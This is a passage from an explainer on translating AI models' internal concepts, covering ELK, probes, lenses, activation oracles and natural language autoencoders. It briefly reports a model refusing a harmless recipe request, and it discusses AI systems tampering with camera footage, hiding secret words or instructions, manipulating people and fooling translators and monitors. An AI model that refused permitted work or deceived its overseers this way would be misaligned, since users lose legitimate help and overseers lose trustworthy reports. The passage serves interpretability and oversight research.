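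This is a good objection to describing a network as a completely alien mind, but it's less clear that it rules out alien parts. Researchers don't have to rely on what a network says, and can establish that a state controls its behaviour before they translate anything. A follower of Davidson could answer that the researchers have found a mechanism and have no grounds for calling it a concept. Whatever it is called, an inspector still has a problem, because it affects what the program does and no one has a translation for it.

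Language models use human languages, so a total failure of translation is unlikely. Davidson grants that we can make sense of local failures against a background of successful translation. A local failure is enough to cause trouble, because an inspector might translate 999 of the states that affect a program's choice of plan and miss the one that determines it.

Davidson denies, though, that even partial failure of translation makes the idea of different schemes clear. If a friend with good eyesight calls a ketch a yawl (both are two-masted sailing boats), we might conclude that he is wrong about the boat or that he uses the word differently. Davidson argues that when people think differently from us, no evidence can force us to say that their concepts differ rather than their beliefs. Other philosophers have disputed his conclusions. Sankey (1990), in *In Defence of Untranslatability*, responds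 to his criticisms and to similar ones from Putnam, and *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) argues that alternative schemes could exist even if every language is translatable.

A state of the SmartVault's predictor might be active both for diamonds and for good pictures of them. As with the horse in bad light, an inspector would have to ask whether the state means "diamond" or "looks like a diamond". The inspector could show the program the back of the picture while keeping the front in view. If the state then switched off, that would suggest it meant "diamond". Such tests may not settle every case, but whichever the state means, the inspector needs to know that pictures activate it.

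### Training new words into a model

Where a human concept is missing, people can try to add one. Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that human and machine concepts differ, and argue that researchers should coin new words both for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that they want to teach to machines. Reusing an old word can hide the difference, as when researchers found a neuron whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would label its concept separately, for example as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

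A new word for a program's concept is shorter than a description and easier to combine with other words. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe one every time, and couldn't form "houseboat". The best words are general enough to reuse but specific enough to inform. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to reuse.

Hewitt and colleagues concede that a long enough description in existing language may be able to express anything, but they argue that long descriptions are too cumbersome to think and talk with. Their case for new words therefore doesn't require any concept to be beyond human understanding. They also disagree that the gap between human and machine concepts will close as models improve, and expect it to widen once machines can do things that people can't.

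A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word with its own embedding and put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". For each prompt, they supply one response with the quality they want and one without it. Training then adjusts only the new embedding to make the first kind of response more likely, so the model behaves exactly as before when the new word is absent.

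In one test, Gemma, a language model from Google, had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding the right number. Random guessing has a 69 per cent chance after 10 guesses. A new word trained to mean "give a different answer" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

That word conveyed a human concept to Gemma. The researchers also trained a word to capture Gemma's own concept of a good response, using responses it had rated highly or poorly. When asked for an "extremely" good response in this new sense, Gemma wrote answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, it refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the responses it had rated lowest, so the word did reveal something about its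 standards.

A word trained like this lets people refer to a concept but does not explain the concept. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) therefore asked the model to describe such words. They trained words for seven qualities, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, in a version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters. On average, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. The model could often describe the words. It wrote that the word for wrong answers meant responses with "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt", although nobody had trained it on a description.

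The researchers checked these descriptions by putting each one into the prompt in place of the new word. A stronger model had compiled long descriptions from the answers to a questionnaire, and these closed 83 per cent of the gap on average. The model's first one-word synonym closed only 25 per cent.

Some synonyms worked even though people would be unlikely to choose them. For the single-sentence word, the model gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. "Lack" makes some sense, since a short answer lacks words, but few people would guess its effect. An English word in a translator's output may therefore mean something different to the model than it does to the reader.

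A description can score well on the substitution test by producing the right behaviour, even if it doesn't give the word's meaning. The description of the wrong-answer word closed 127 per cent of the gap, more than the word itself. Its instructions to be confused or unhelpful, answer with random words or characters and make spelling mistakes would spoil almost any answer. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the researchers suspect that the stronger model may simply have detected all the "likes" in the questionnaire answers.

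The seven qualities were also ones that people had chosen and could already name. A later experiment used a less familiar quality, which a response has if Gemini assigns it a higher probability than it assigns to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67 per cent of the time with a trained word and 28 per cent of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. People can define this quality but would struggle to recognise it when reading a response, so it is closer to the machine concepts that motivated the method.

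### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

The researchers began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. They compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that satisfied

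*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻

at every step *t*, where *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation on the chosen continuation and *z*ₜ⁻ the activation on a worse one. In words, the concept had to be at least as present in the better plan as in the worse plan throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. They favoured directions that used few of the network's values.

The researchers discarded most of the candidate concepts they found. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in the relevant positions. After training on some examples of the concept, this version had to do better on others. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could reconstruct the directions representing those concepts at least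 as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games could.

Each grandmaster solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
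| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near the black king, then retreated it to that square. This seemingly minor pawn move weakened the king enough that White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4.

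Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the results don't support a stronger claim. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3 across the concepts. The later puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. No grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think players of this strength look for such moves anyway.

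If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they learned them from examples, without a name or a definition. The researchers describe the concept behind the queen sacrifice as using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, often by improving where one's own pieces stand. That description would fit many chess plans, and the researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common for AlphaZero.

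## How closely the two schemes must match

No two conceptual schemes match exactly, so an inspector has to decide how close the match must be in coverage, accuracy and stability. Coverage is whether people have a concept for what matters in the program's state. Accuracy is whether the translator applies that concept correctly. Stability is whether the match holds in unfamiliar cases, where things that used to occur together may no longer do so.

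"Alive" is an example of a concept whose criteria no longer always agree. A person's breathing, heartbeat and brain activity used to stop within minutes of each other, so nobody had to say which of them the word referred to. Then ventilators made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had stopped for good, and doctors had to decide which of these determined whether a patient was alive.

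Good coverage doesn't guarantee a usable translation. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) requires every concept to mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, so that the model's concept of "round" covers everything the user calls round. It also requires the model to combine concepts in ways the user can follow, because nobody can make sense of a rule with a thousand conditions, however familiar each one is. A translation can also be wrong even if it preserves all the relations between concepts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives an example in which the "Latin" concepts are related to each other exactly as the "English" ones are but have the opposite meanings, so someone has to check individual concepts and swap the labels.

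### Tiny machines

Christiano examined the problem of coverage in 2021, when he defined the correspondence map c, which discards whatever people can't represent. If a program models bacteria but the people asking about Alice have never heard of them, c keeps "Alice is sick" and drops the bacteria, so the course of her illness looks random.

A more worrying case is a plan that builds tiny machines for which people have no concept. The translation would show people in control, even though the machines could easily overpower them and computers made of such machines were determining the future. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but he changed his mind for roughly the following reasons.

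1. People don't have to judge the machines now. If they stay safe and keep thinking well, and their AI keeps their options open, they will eventually learn about the machines and can decide then.
2. People can already say in their own terms what it means to be safe and to think well.
3. The machines can spoil this only by having effects that people could describe in those terms, such as an injury or a changed decision.
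4. A program that causes this trouble, or is capable of preventing it, must understand something about those effects.
5. A translator that reports the effects correctly may therefore be enough, even if it can't describe the machines.

The third step is convincing for injuries and loss of control, but less so for harm to others. The machines might create beings that can suffer, and people might lack the concepts to recognise this. Christiano and colleagues accept that judging the moral value of an alien form of life may require concepts that people don't have yet. They would leave such judgements to wiser people in the future, which works only if the harm doesn't happen before then.

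Christiano also tried the argument on harder cases. In one, the machines slightly bias events in people's brains that everyone had thought were random, so that people choose to make more paperclips. People can detect this bias without knowing how the machines work. Suppose a person makes 10,000 choices that should be like coin tosses, and 5,200 of them go the way that leads to more paperclips. Chance would send 5,200 or more that way only about 3 times in 100,000. To notice this, people need to know which option leads to more paperclips, and they can ask that in ordinary words.

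In another case, the harm takes decades to appear, but the program predicts only a few weeks ahead. Christiano replies that if the program is using the machines to cause trouble, or could stop them, it must be reasoning abstractly about their long-term effects. People would then need to translate its reasoning about consequences rather than about the machines themselves.

The program might also leave the reasoning to computers built out of the machines. Christiano argues that the program must then either understand why those computers will choose actions with a certain effect or simulate what they compute. Either way, the program contains the knowledge, and a translator could access it.

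This last reply is the weakest, because a program can start a process without working out where it leads. *Is ELK enough?* describes cases in which the plan contains all the information needed to locate the diamond, but with some reasonable kinds of predictor, even a direct translator would answer "yes" wherever the diamond was. The program's ignorance of a fact wouldn't necessarily protect people from it, because the SmartVault's search for plans is separate from its predictor. The search could choose a plan that builds a second AI simply because the predicted footage looks good, even if no part of the system had worked out what the second AI would do with the diamond.

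Christiano said he was "certainly not confident" in his conclusion. He also assumed that people would otherwise be able to compete with their AI.

### Answering only straightforward questions

Christiano and colleagues later defined a task, narrow elicitation, that requires no more of a translator than this argument does. The translator has to answer only questions that people already understand and that would have an unambiguous answer for anyone who knew what was happening. It doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases.

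They care most about why people look safe on camera. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met people's needs, they went on living normal lives, and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could show actors, robots built to look human, or the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each of these cases, someone has to make an effort for the footage to look normal. The translator must distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but it doesn't have to describe them. "It happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer for any of them.

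For example, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7. If tiny machines in his brain tipped the choice, "it was random" is still an acceptable explanation, because people had no better one in mind. Then she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris. If a machine has replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, "he learned it in school" is plainly false, and the translator must not produce it.

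Translation can work even when the human concept is a poor one. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the program models viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the translator should report that miasma was present, since people use the word for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If someone used the guest list to poison all ten, the translator should not report miasma. Christiano and colleagues wouldn't count a mistake here as a failure of the translator, though, because the idea of miasma is too vague.

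They think there is a good chance narrow elicitation is enough for safety. People who are clearly alive, healthy and free to think can leave the harder questions to their future selves. If a plan makes it unclear whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong, so a planner can reject it without settling the question.

They also sketch how an AI could choose plans on this basis. A person compares the versions of themselves that different plans would produce by tomorrow, such as one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and picks the one they would rather trust with the next choice. That version picks another, and so on, until someone far along the chain judges the plan as a whole. The AI must predict all these choices, but rough predictions are enough because it can mostly rely on people not wanting to lose their power to decide. Errors could build up along the chain, but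 Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk whenever they make a choice that affects who they will become.

The narrow task requires the program to have counterparts for human concepts, but it doesn't require people to have counterparts for all of the program's concepts. Researchers disagree about whether a very capable program would meet even this weaker condition. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth expects most human concepts to translate faithfully into a strong AI's scheme, without the translations being extremely long. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, doubts this, and Wentworth puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent.

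Narrow elicitation also can't detect subtle manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advert chosen to make them devote their life to making paperclips five years later. Nothing looks wrong to the viewer at any point, so no straightforward question would reveal the manipulation.

Christiano and colleagues propose comparing possible futures instead. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 adverts and now has no preference among them. If 999 of the resulting versions of the viewer think a world full of paperclips would be bad and one thinks it would be wonderful, the one who disagrees is suspect, even if nobody knows how the advert worked.

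This comparison gives the wrong result when the healthy case is the unusual one. If people could think clearly only in air much like today's, and most other mixtures slowly drove them mad, the majority opinion across all the mixtures would be that of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour conditions close to those people are adapted to. Someone has to judge which conditions those are, because comparing futures can't settle it.

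### Signs of a missing concept

To detect that a concept is missing before anyone has identified it, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, suggest looking for known concepts that seem to contradict each other. They imagine someone who thinks the Earth is flat, navigates by their distances to the North and South Poles, and expects to get further from one pole whenever they get closer to the other. But on a round Earth, someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two distances make sense together only once the flat-earther has a concept of depth below a curved surface.

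To turn this into a test, the researchers compare directions in a network's activations. Let *z* be the similarity between the directions for two known concepts, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the similarity of each to a third direction, which an algorithm found without human labels. All three numbers lie between −1 and 1. The concepts are "frustrated" if

sign(*z*) ≠ sign(*s*₁ × *s*₂).

For the flat-earther, *z* is negative because one distance normally rises as the other falls. Depth reduces both distances, so *s*₁ and *s*₂ are also negative, and their product is positive, which doesn't match the sign of *z*. This mismatch is a hint that something else affects the two known concepts, though it isn't a logical contradiction, since three quantities can easily be related in this way.

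The test depends on how one measures similarity. An ordinary geometric measure treats all directions in the activations alike. Parisini and colleagues also used a task-aligned measure, which gives weight to a direction only if moving along it changes a classifier's answer when the classifier is unsure. They scored frustration from 0 to 1 by the strongest mismatch they could find.

They first tried this on 600 artificial datasets, where they controlled how the unknown concepts related to the known ones. The average task-aligned score was 0.016 when the two were independent and 0.037 when the unknown concepts opposed the pattern among the known ones. The ordinary score stayed close to 0.008. Models that could use only the known concepts were right 78 per cent of the time when the two were independent and 70 per cent when they were opposed, while unrestricted models were right about 94 per cent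 of the time in both cases. The task-aligned score also rose to 0.028 when the unknown concepts reinforced the known pattern, so a raised score is not a reliable sign of frustration.

The researchers then took two real tasks and trained concept bottleneck models with and without a third concept.

| | Sarcastic or not | Gull or tern |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 28,000 headlines | 887 photographs |
| Known concepts | positive sentiment, negative sentiment | white upperparts, gull-like shape |
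| Third concept | intensity of sentiment | solid wing pattern |
| Frustration without the third concept | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Frustration with it | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Accuracy without it | 72.8% | 63.9% |
| Accuracy with it | 80.5% | 75.5% |

The evidence from these tasks is thin. The fall in frustration had a p-value of 0.0488 in both tasks, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and the gains in accuracy were not statistically significant. Each comparison used ten splits of the data with overlapping training sets, which makes p-values lower than they should be. The researchers also chose the third concept knowing that it would form a frustrated trio. They showed that frustration falls when people supply the right concept, but not that a high frustration score would help anyone find that concept.

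The task-aligned measure suits the argument about tiny machines, because a missing concept changes the measure only if the concept affects an outcome people have named.

### How often a translator may be wrong

A translator can be inaccurate even if the two schemes match perfectly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, assume that the program and the people share all their variables and that every question refers to exactly one of them. They prove that training can produce the equivalent of a human simulator, even if every label is right, when it rewards answers according to an evaluator's best guess and depends only on how well the program behaves. The theorem doesn't show that this outcome is likely, and it doesn't cover methods that favour some internal workings over others.

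How accurate the translator must be depends on what people use it for. Suppose it detects 97 per cent of tampering, correctly clears 97 per cent of states without tampering, and tampering occurs in 1 state in 1,000. In 100,000 states, we would expect the following.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 97 | 3 |
| No tampering | 2,997 | 96,903 |

Only 97 of the 3,094 alarms are true, or about 3 per cent. The translator would be nearly useless if every alarm shut down a power station, but quite useful if an alarm only meant trying a different plan. In that case, people would lose 3 per cent of the harmless plans, and the share of tampering among the remaining plans would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 32,000.

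This last figure assumes that plans are picked at random, but the SmartVault searches for the plan with the best-looking footage. Suppose the 100,000 states come from 100,000 different plans, and the footage from the 100 that involve tampering looks better than the footage from all the others. The translator rejects 97 of those 100, and the search picks one of the remaining 3, so a translator that is right 97 per cent of the time fails to protect the diamond.

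A second translator could reduce the false alarms. If its errors were independent of the first one's, both would raise an alarm in about 94 cases of tampering and 90 harmless cases, so about half of the joint alarms would be true. But two human simulators that imitate the same viewer would make the same mistakes, so adding the second would not reduce the false alarms.

For a search, false reassurance is much worse than a false alarm. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to the work of Christiano and colleagues, therefore sets a one-sided standard. A translator asked whether the diamond is safe may wrongly answer "no", but must never wrongly answer "yes". A translator that always answered "no" would meet this standard, so the paper also requires a "yes" in at least one case that people can't label.

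### When familiar concepts come apart

If a method could always produce a translator that meets the one-sided standard, people could add its new "yes" answers to their labelled cases, train another translator and repeat. *Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that this would eventually produce a translator that answers every question correctly, including questions about cases so strange that the answer seems to depend on what people value. The labels contained only plain facts, so it is unclear where the knowledge of values would come from.

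A reply in the discussion gives the example of a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth, so it's unclear whether the dog counts as healthy. A mirror-image diamond would still be a diamond, and nobody would mind. A translator seems to need to know what people want from a dog and from a diamond to know that mirroring matters only for the dog.

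Other commenters answered that the translator could label such cases ambiguous. A planner could then choose only plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. This fits the narrow task, but the translator would have to recognise that the mirrored dog is a borderline case even though it looks normal.

Asking about consequences works better here. The question "Will the dog be able to eat food from Earth?" has a clear answer that reveals the problem. An owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules wouldn't think to ask it, but might well ask whether the dog will be alive in a month. Broad questions about outcomes are probably safer than questions about whether a familiar word still applies.

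Experiments on language models show a similar separation between truth and honesty. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on subjects such as logic, fiction and empirical facts. The probes scored above 0.95 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) on the kind of statement they were trained on, and they also did well on the other kinds.

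The researchers then tested cases where truth and honesty differ. In one set, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie. In another, the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. The probes scored only about 0.55 on these sets.

A probe trained on all the kinds of case did well on every one, so the model's activations contained the information. The earlier probes had learned a direction that matched it only in familiar cases. This is encouraging about the program's concepts but less so about the translator, which needed labelled examples of the unfamiliar cases. The model may also not rely on the new probe's direction, since pushing the activations along it made the model's answers slightly worse.

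Further training can also disturb the match. In two models trained only to predict text, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, probes trained on ordinary statements scored 0.74 at detecting answers changed to please a user. In the chat versions of these models, such probes scored 0.59 and 0.62.

Even a superficial change in the text can make a translator fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a finding by Kumar that a change of writing style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to chance accuracy. It also cites work suggesting that a new context rotates and rescales the direction that represents truth without destroying it. If so, a fixed translator can stop working while the program's concept stays intact, and an inspector who tested the translator only on familiar text would have no warning.

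## Methods that turn a language model's states into text

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so an inspector who relies on probes has to guess in advance which human concepts matter. Other methods draw on more of the human vocabulary, from a long list of single words to whole paragraphs of English. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to find something nobody thought to look for, but it also makes it easier for the translation to include things that are not in the activation.

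### Methods with a fixed list of outputs

The logit lens can return any token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. At its last layer, a language model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, *W*, to score how likely each token is to come next. The logit lens multiplies an activation *h* from an earlier layer by the same matrix and lists the tokens that score highest in *Wh*. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The token "C" might enter the top twenty at the sixth layer and reach first place at the last.

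The logit lens treats the earlier layers as if they stored information in the same format as the last one, which they often don't. The tuned lens corrects for the difference with a linear map for each layer, fitted to predict the model's final output as well as possible. But a map fitted this way favours information about what the model is about to write over information about what it is working on.

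Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the Jacobian lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words at some point, though not necessarily next. For each layer ℓ, the lens uses the matrix

*J*ℓ = E[∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)].

The fraction describes how a tiny change to the activation at position *t* would change the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one, *t*′. E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying an activation by *J*ℓ, rescaling it and then multiplying by *W* gives a score for every token. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" scored highly along the way, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the output.

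The Jacobian lens works best in the middle layers, from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through Sonnet 4.5. It returns single tokens, but many concepts need several. Barez and colleagues point out that if the lens returns "photo", an inspector can't tell whether the concept is photoperiodism or something else. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction for each candidate phrase from its text alone and ranking the phrases by how well their directions match the activation.

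A sparse autoencoder uses its own large dictionary of directions, called features, instead of the model's vocabulary. It learns them as researchers train it to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few features. This training needs no human labels, so a feature may correspond to something nobody anticipated. A person or a language model then names each feature after examining the texts in which it is most active. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a language model that writes these names from the directions alone.

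### Inserting an activation into a prompt

In 2024, two groups showed that a language model can put an activation into words without extra training. In *Patchscopes*, one of the groups (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) took an activation from one prompt and inserted it into another, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". The inserted activation replaces the one at the question mark, and the pattern leads the model to repeat whatever the activation represents. Inserting it at the X in a prompt such as "Tell me facts about X" gives a longer answer.

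The researchers used this method to follow the last word of "Alexander the Great" through the layers of a model. The output first referred to Great Britain, then to the Great Depression, and only later to Alexander. The activation is the only thing carried over from the first prompt to the second, so any details about the first prompt must come from the activation. But the model can add facts after the insertion, so a fact in the answer may not have been in the activation.

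Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) used a similar method in *SelfIE*. They gave the model prompts that ask it to repeat or summarise a message, and put the activation in place of the message. To separate the activation's contribution from the model's tendency to continue a sentence, they compared the probability of each word in a description with and without the activation. For the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", this comparison can show whether the activation supports the whole sentence or only the name of the mountain. In descriptions of simulated game worlds, their method recovered 60 to 80 per cent of the information about the state of objects, about as much as a probe trained on 100 examples.

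The drawback is that an ordinary language model was never trained on input with a middle-layer activation in place of a word, and the unfamiliar input can distort its answer.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

A language model could be trained to describe activations, but nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around this by using prompts to put known content into the activations. For example, a prompt might tell an assistant to convey "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The researchers record the resulting activations, and a language model that has seen the prompt writes a question about the assistant's manner, along with the correct answer. A second model, the decoder, then learns to answer the question from the activations without seeing the prompt.

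Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to about a million training examples and called the resulting models activation oracles. Some examples came from Pan and colleagues' data. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. In the rest, the model being trained had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations, a task that needs no human labels and can use any text.

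An oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If *v* has length 200 and *h* has length 10, the formula shrinks *v* to length 10 before adding it. One oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, even if their lengths differ greatly.

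The main tests used models that withhold information. For one test, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2, each to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. When Karvonen and colleagues gave it activations from conversations that didn't contain the word and asked for the secret, it was right 21 per cent of the time. The best earlier method that used internal states was right 4 per cent of the time.

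In another test, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters followed encoded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of the same kind. According to Anthropic, this was the only task on which the oracles were neither best nor tied for best, because people could get the model to reveal the instruction through clever prompting alone.

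An oracle could answer many questions correctly just by reconstructing the text the model had been given. Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave them only a name, such as "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to identify the person's favourite food or sport from the activations. In the openly available models, accuracy was about 5 per cent without oracle training and about 14 per cent with it. In Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35 per cent. Accuracy was low, but the text contained none of the answers, so the oracles must have recovered some of what the models had learned.

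Better questions improve the results somewhat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model cut another model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. On their set of tests, where 0 is chance, replacing Pan and colleagues' data with these questions raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. Further changes, including using activations from several layers at once, raised it to 0.435. Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gains marginal and say the new oracles are mainly more pleasant to use because their answers are less vague.

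They also found that one activation is often not enough. When they asked the original oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than the same model's score when it answered from the full text.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes another design for answering questions, in which an encoder compresses the activations into a short list of active concepts and a decoder must use that list to predict the text that follows. Any answer about the activations must also be based on the list, so the design combines the free text of an oracle with something like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

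In all of these systems, human concepts come from the training answers and the inspector's question. A property that nobody asks about may never appear in the oracle's answers. A question can also prompt a plausible guess, because an oracle answers even when the activation doesn't contain the information needed.

### The natural language autoencoder

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English without being given a list of concepts or a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the NLA to a sparse autoencoder, with the English description replacing the code that a sparse autoencoder would write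 in its own dictionary.

The method starts with three copies of the same language model. One, the target, stays unchanged. The other two become the activation verbalizer (AV), which describes an activation in text, and the activation reconstructor (AR), which tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. A single activation goes through the following steps.

1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one layer, usually somewhat past the middle. They scale *h* to length 1.
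2. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with a rescaled copy of *h* where one of the words should be. It writes a description, *z*, in a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads *z* but never sees *h* or the original text. It has only the layers of the target up to the one that produced *h*.
4. A fitted linear map converts the reconstructor's last activation into its guess, AR(*z*). The map is necessary because the reconstructor has read a description of the activation, while the target had read the original text.

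Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the activation and the guess:

loss = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖².

The average covers many activations and the various descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each. To make the result easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the mean of all the activations. Guessing the mean every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

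Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they occur equally often. Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from the mean to each is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.6, 0.4) for the first and (0.4, 0.6) for the second, the squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 each time, and the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If better descriptions change the outputs to (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), the error falls to 0.18 and the FVE rises to 0.64.

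### How the training works

If the verbalizer starts as a plain copy of the target, it writes nonsense, for the same reason that Patchscopes can fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give it a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and record the target's activation at each cut. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the same text and lists the four or five features that would be most important to a language model for predicting what comes next.

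One of these texts is a history of Korea that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary mentions the formal style of a historical chronicle, the cabinet meeting the text is about to describe, and the unfinished name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learns to produce such summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. This training typically gives a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3 to 0.4.

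The next stage uses reinforcement learning and needs no summaries. In the versions for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. The closer the reconstructor's guess from a description is to *h*, the higher that description's reward. If two descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.18 and 0.32, the first gets the higher reward. Training then makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that received higher rewards than others of the same activation. At the same time, the reconstructor is trained to reduce its error on the same descriptions.

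The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps adds about the same amount each time. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

An FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70 per cent of the statements in a description are true, and the score gives no extra weight to the facts an inspector cares about most. If the difference between a real diamond and a convincing picture accounted for 1 per cent of the variance in a program's activations, a description could leave it out and still score 0.99. The score rewards the verbalizer for mentioning whatever changes the activation most, which may be the topic or style of the text.

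### Where the human concepts come from

The loss does not require readable text, so the verbalizer could receive the full reward for gibberish that the reconstructor can decode. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise.

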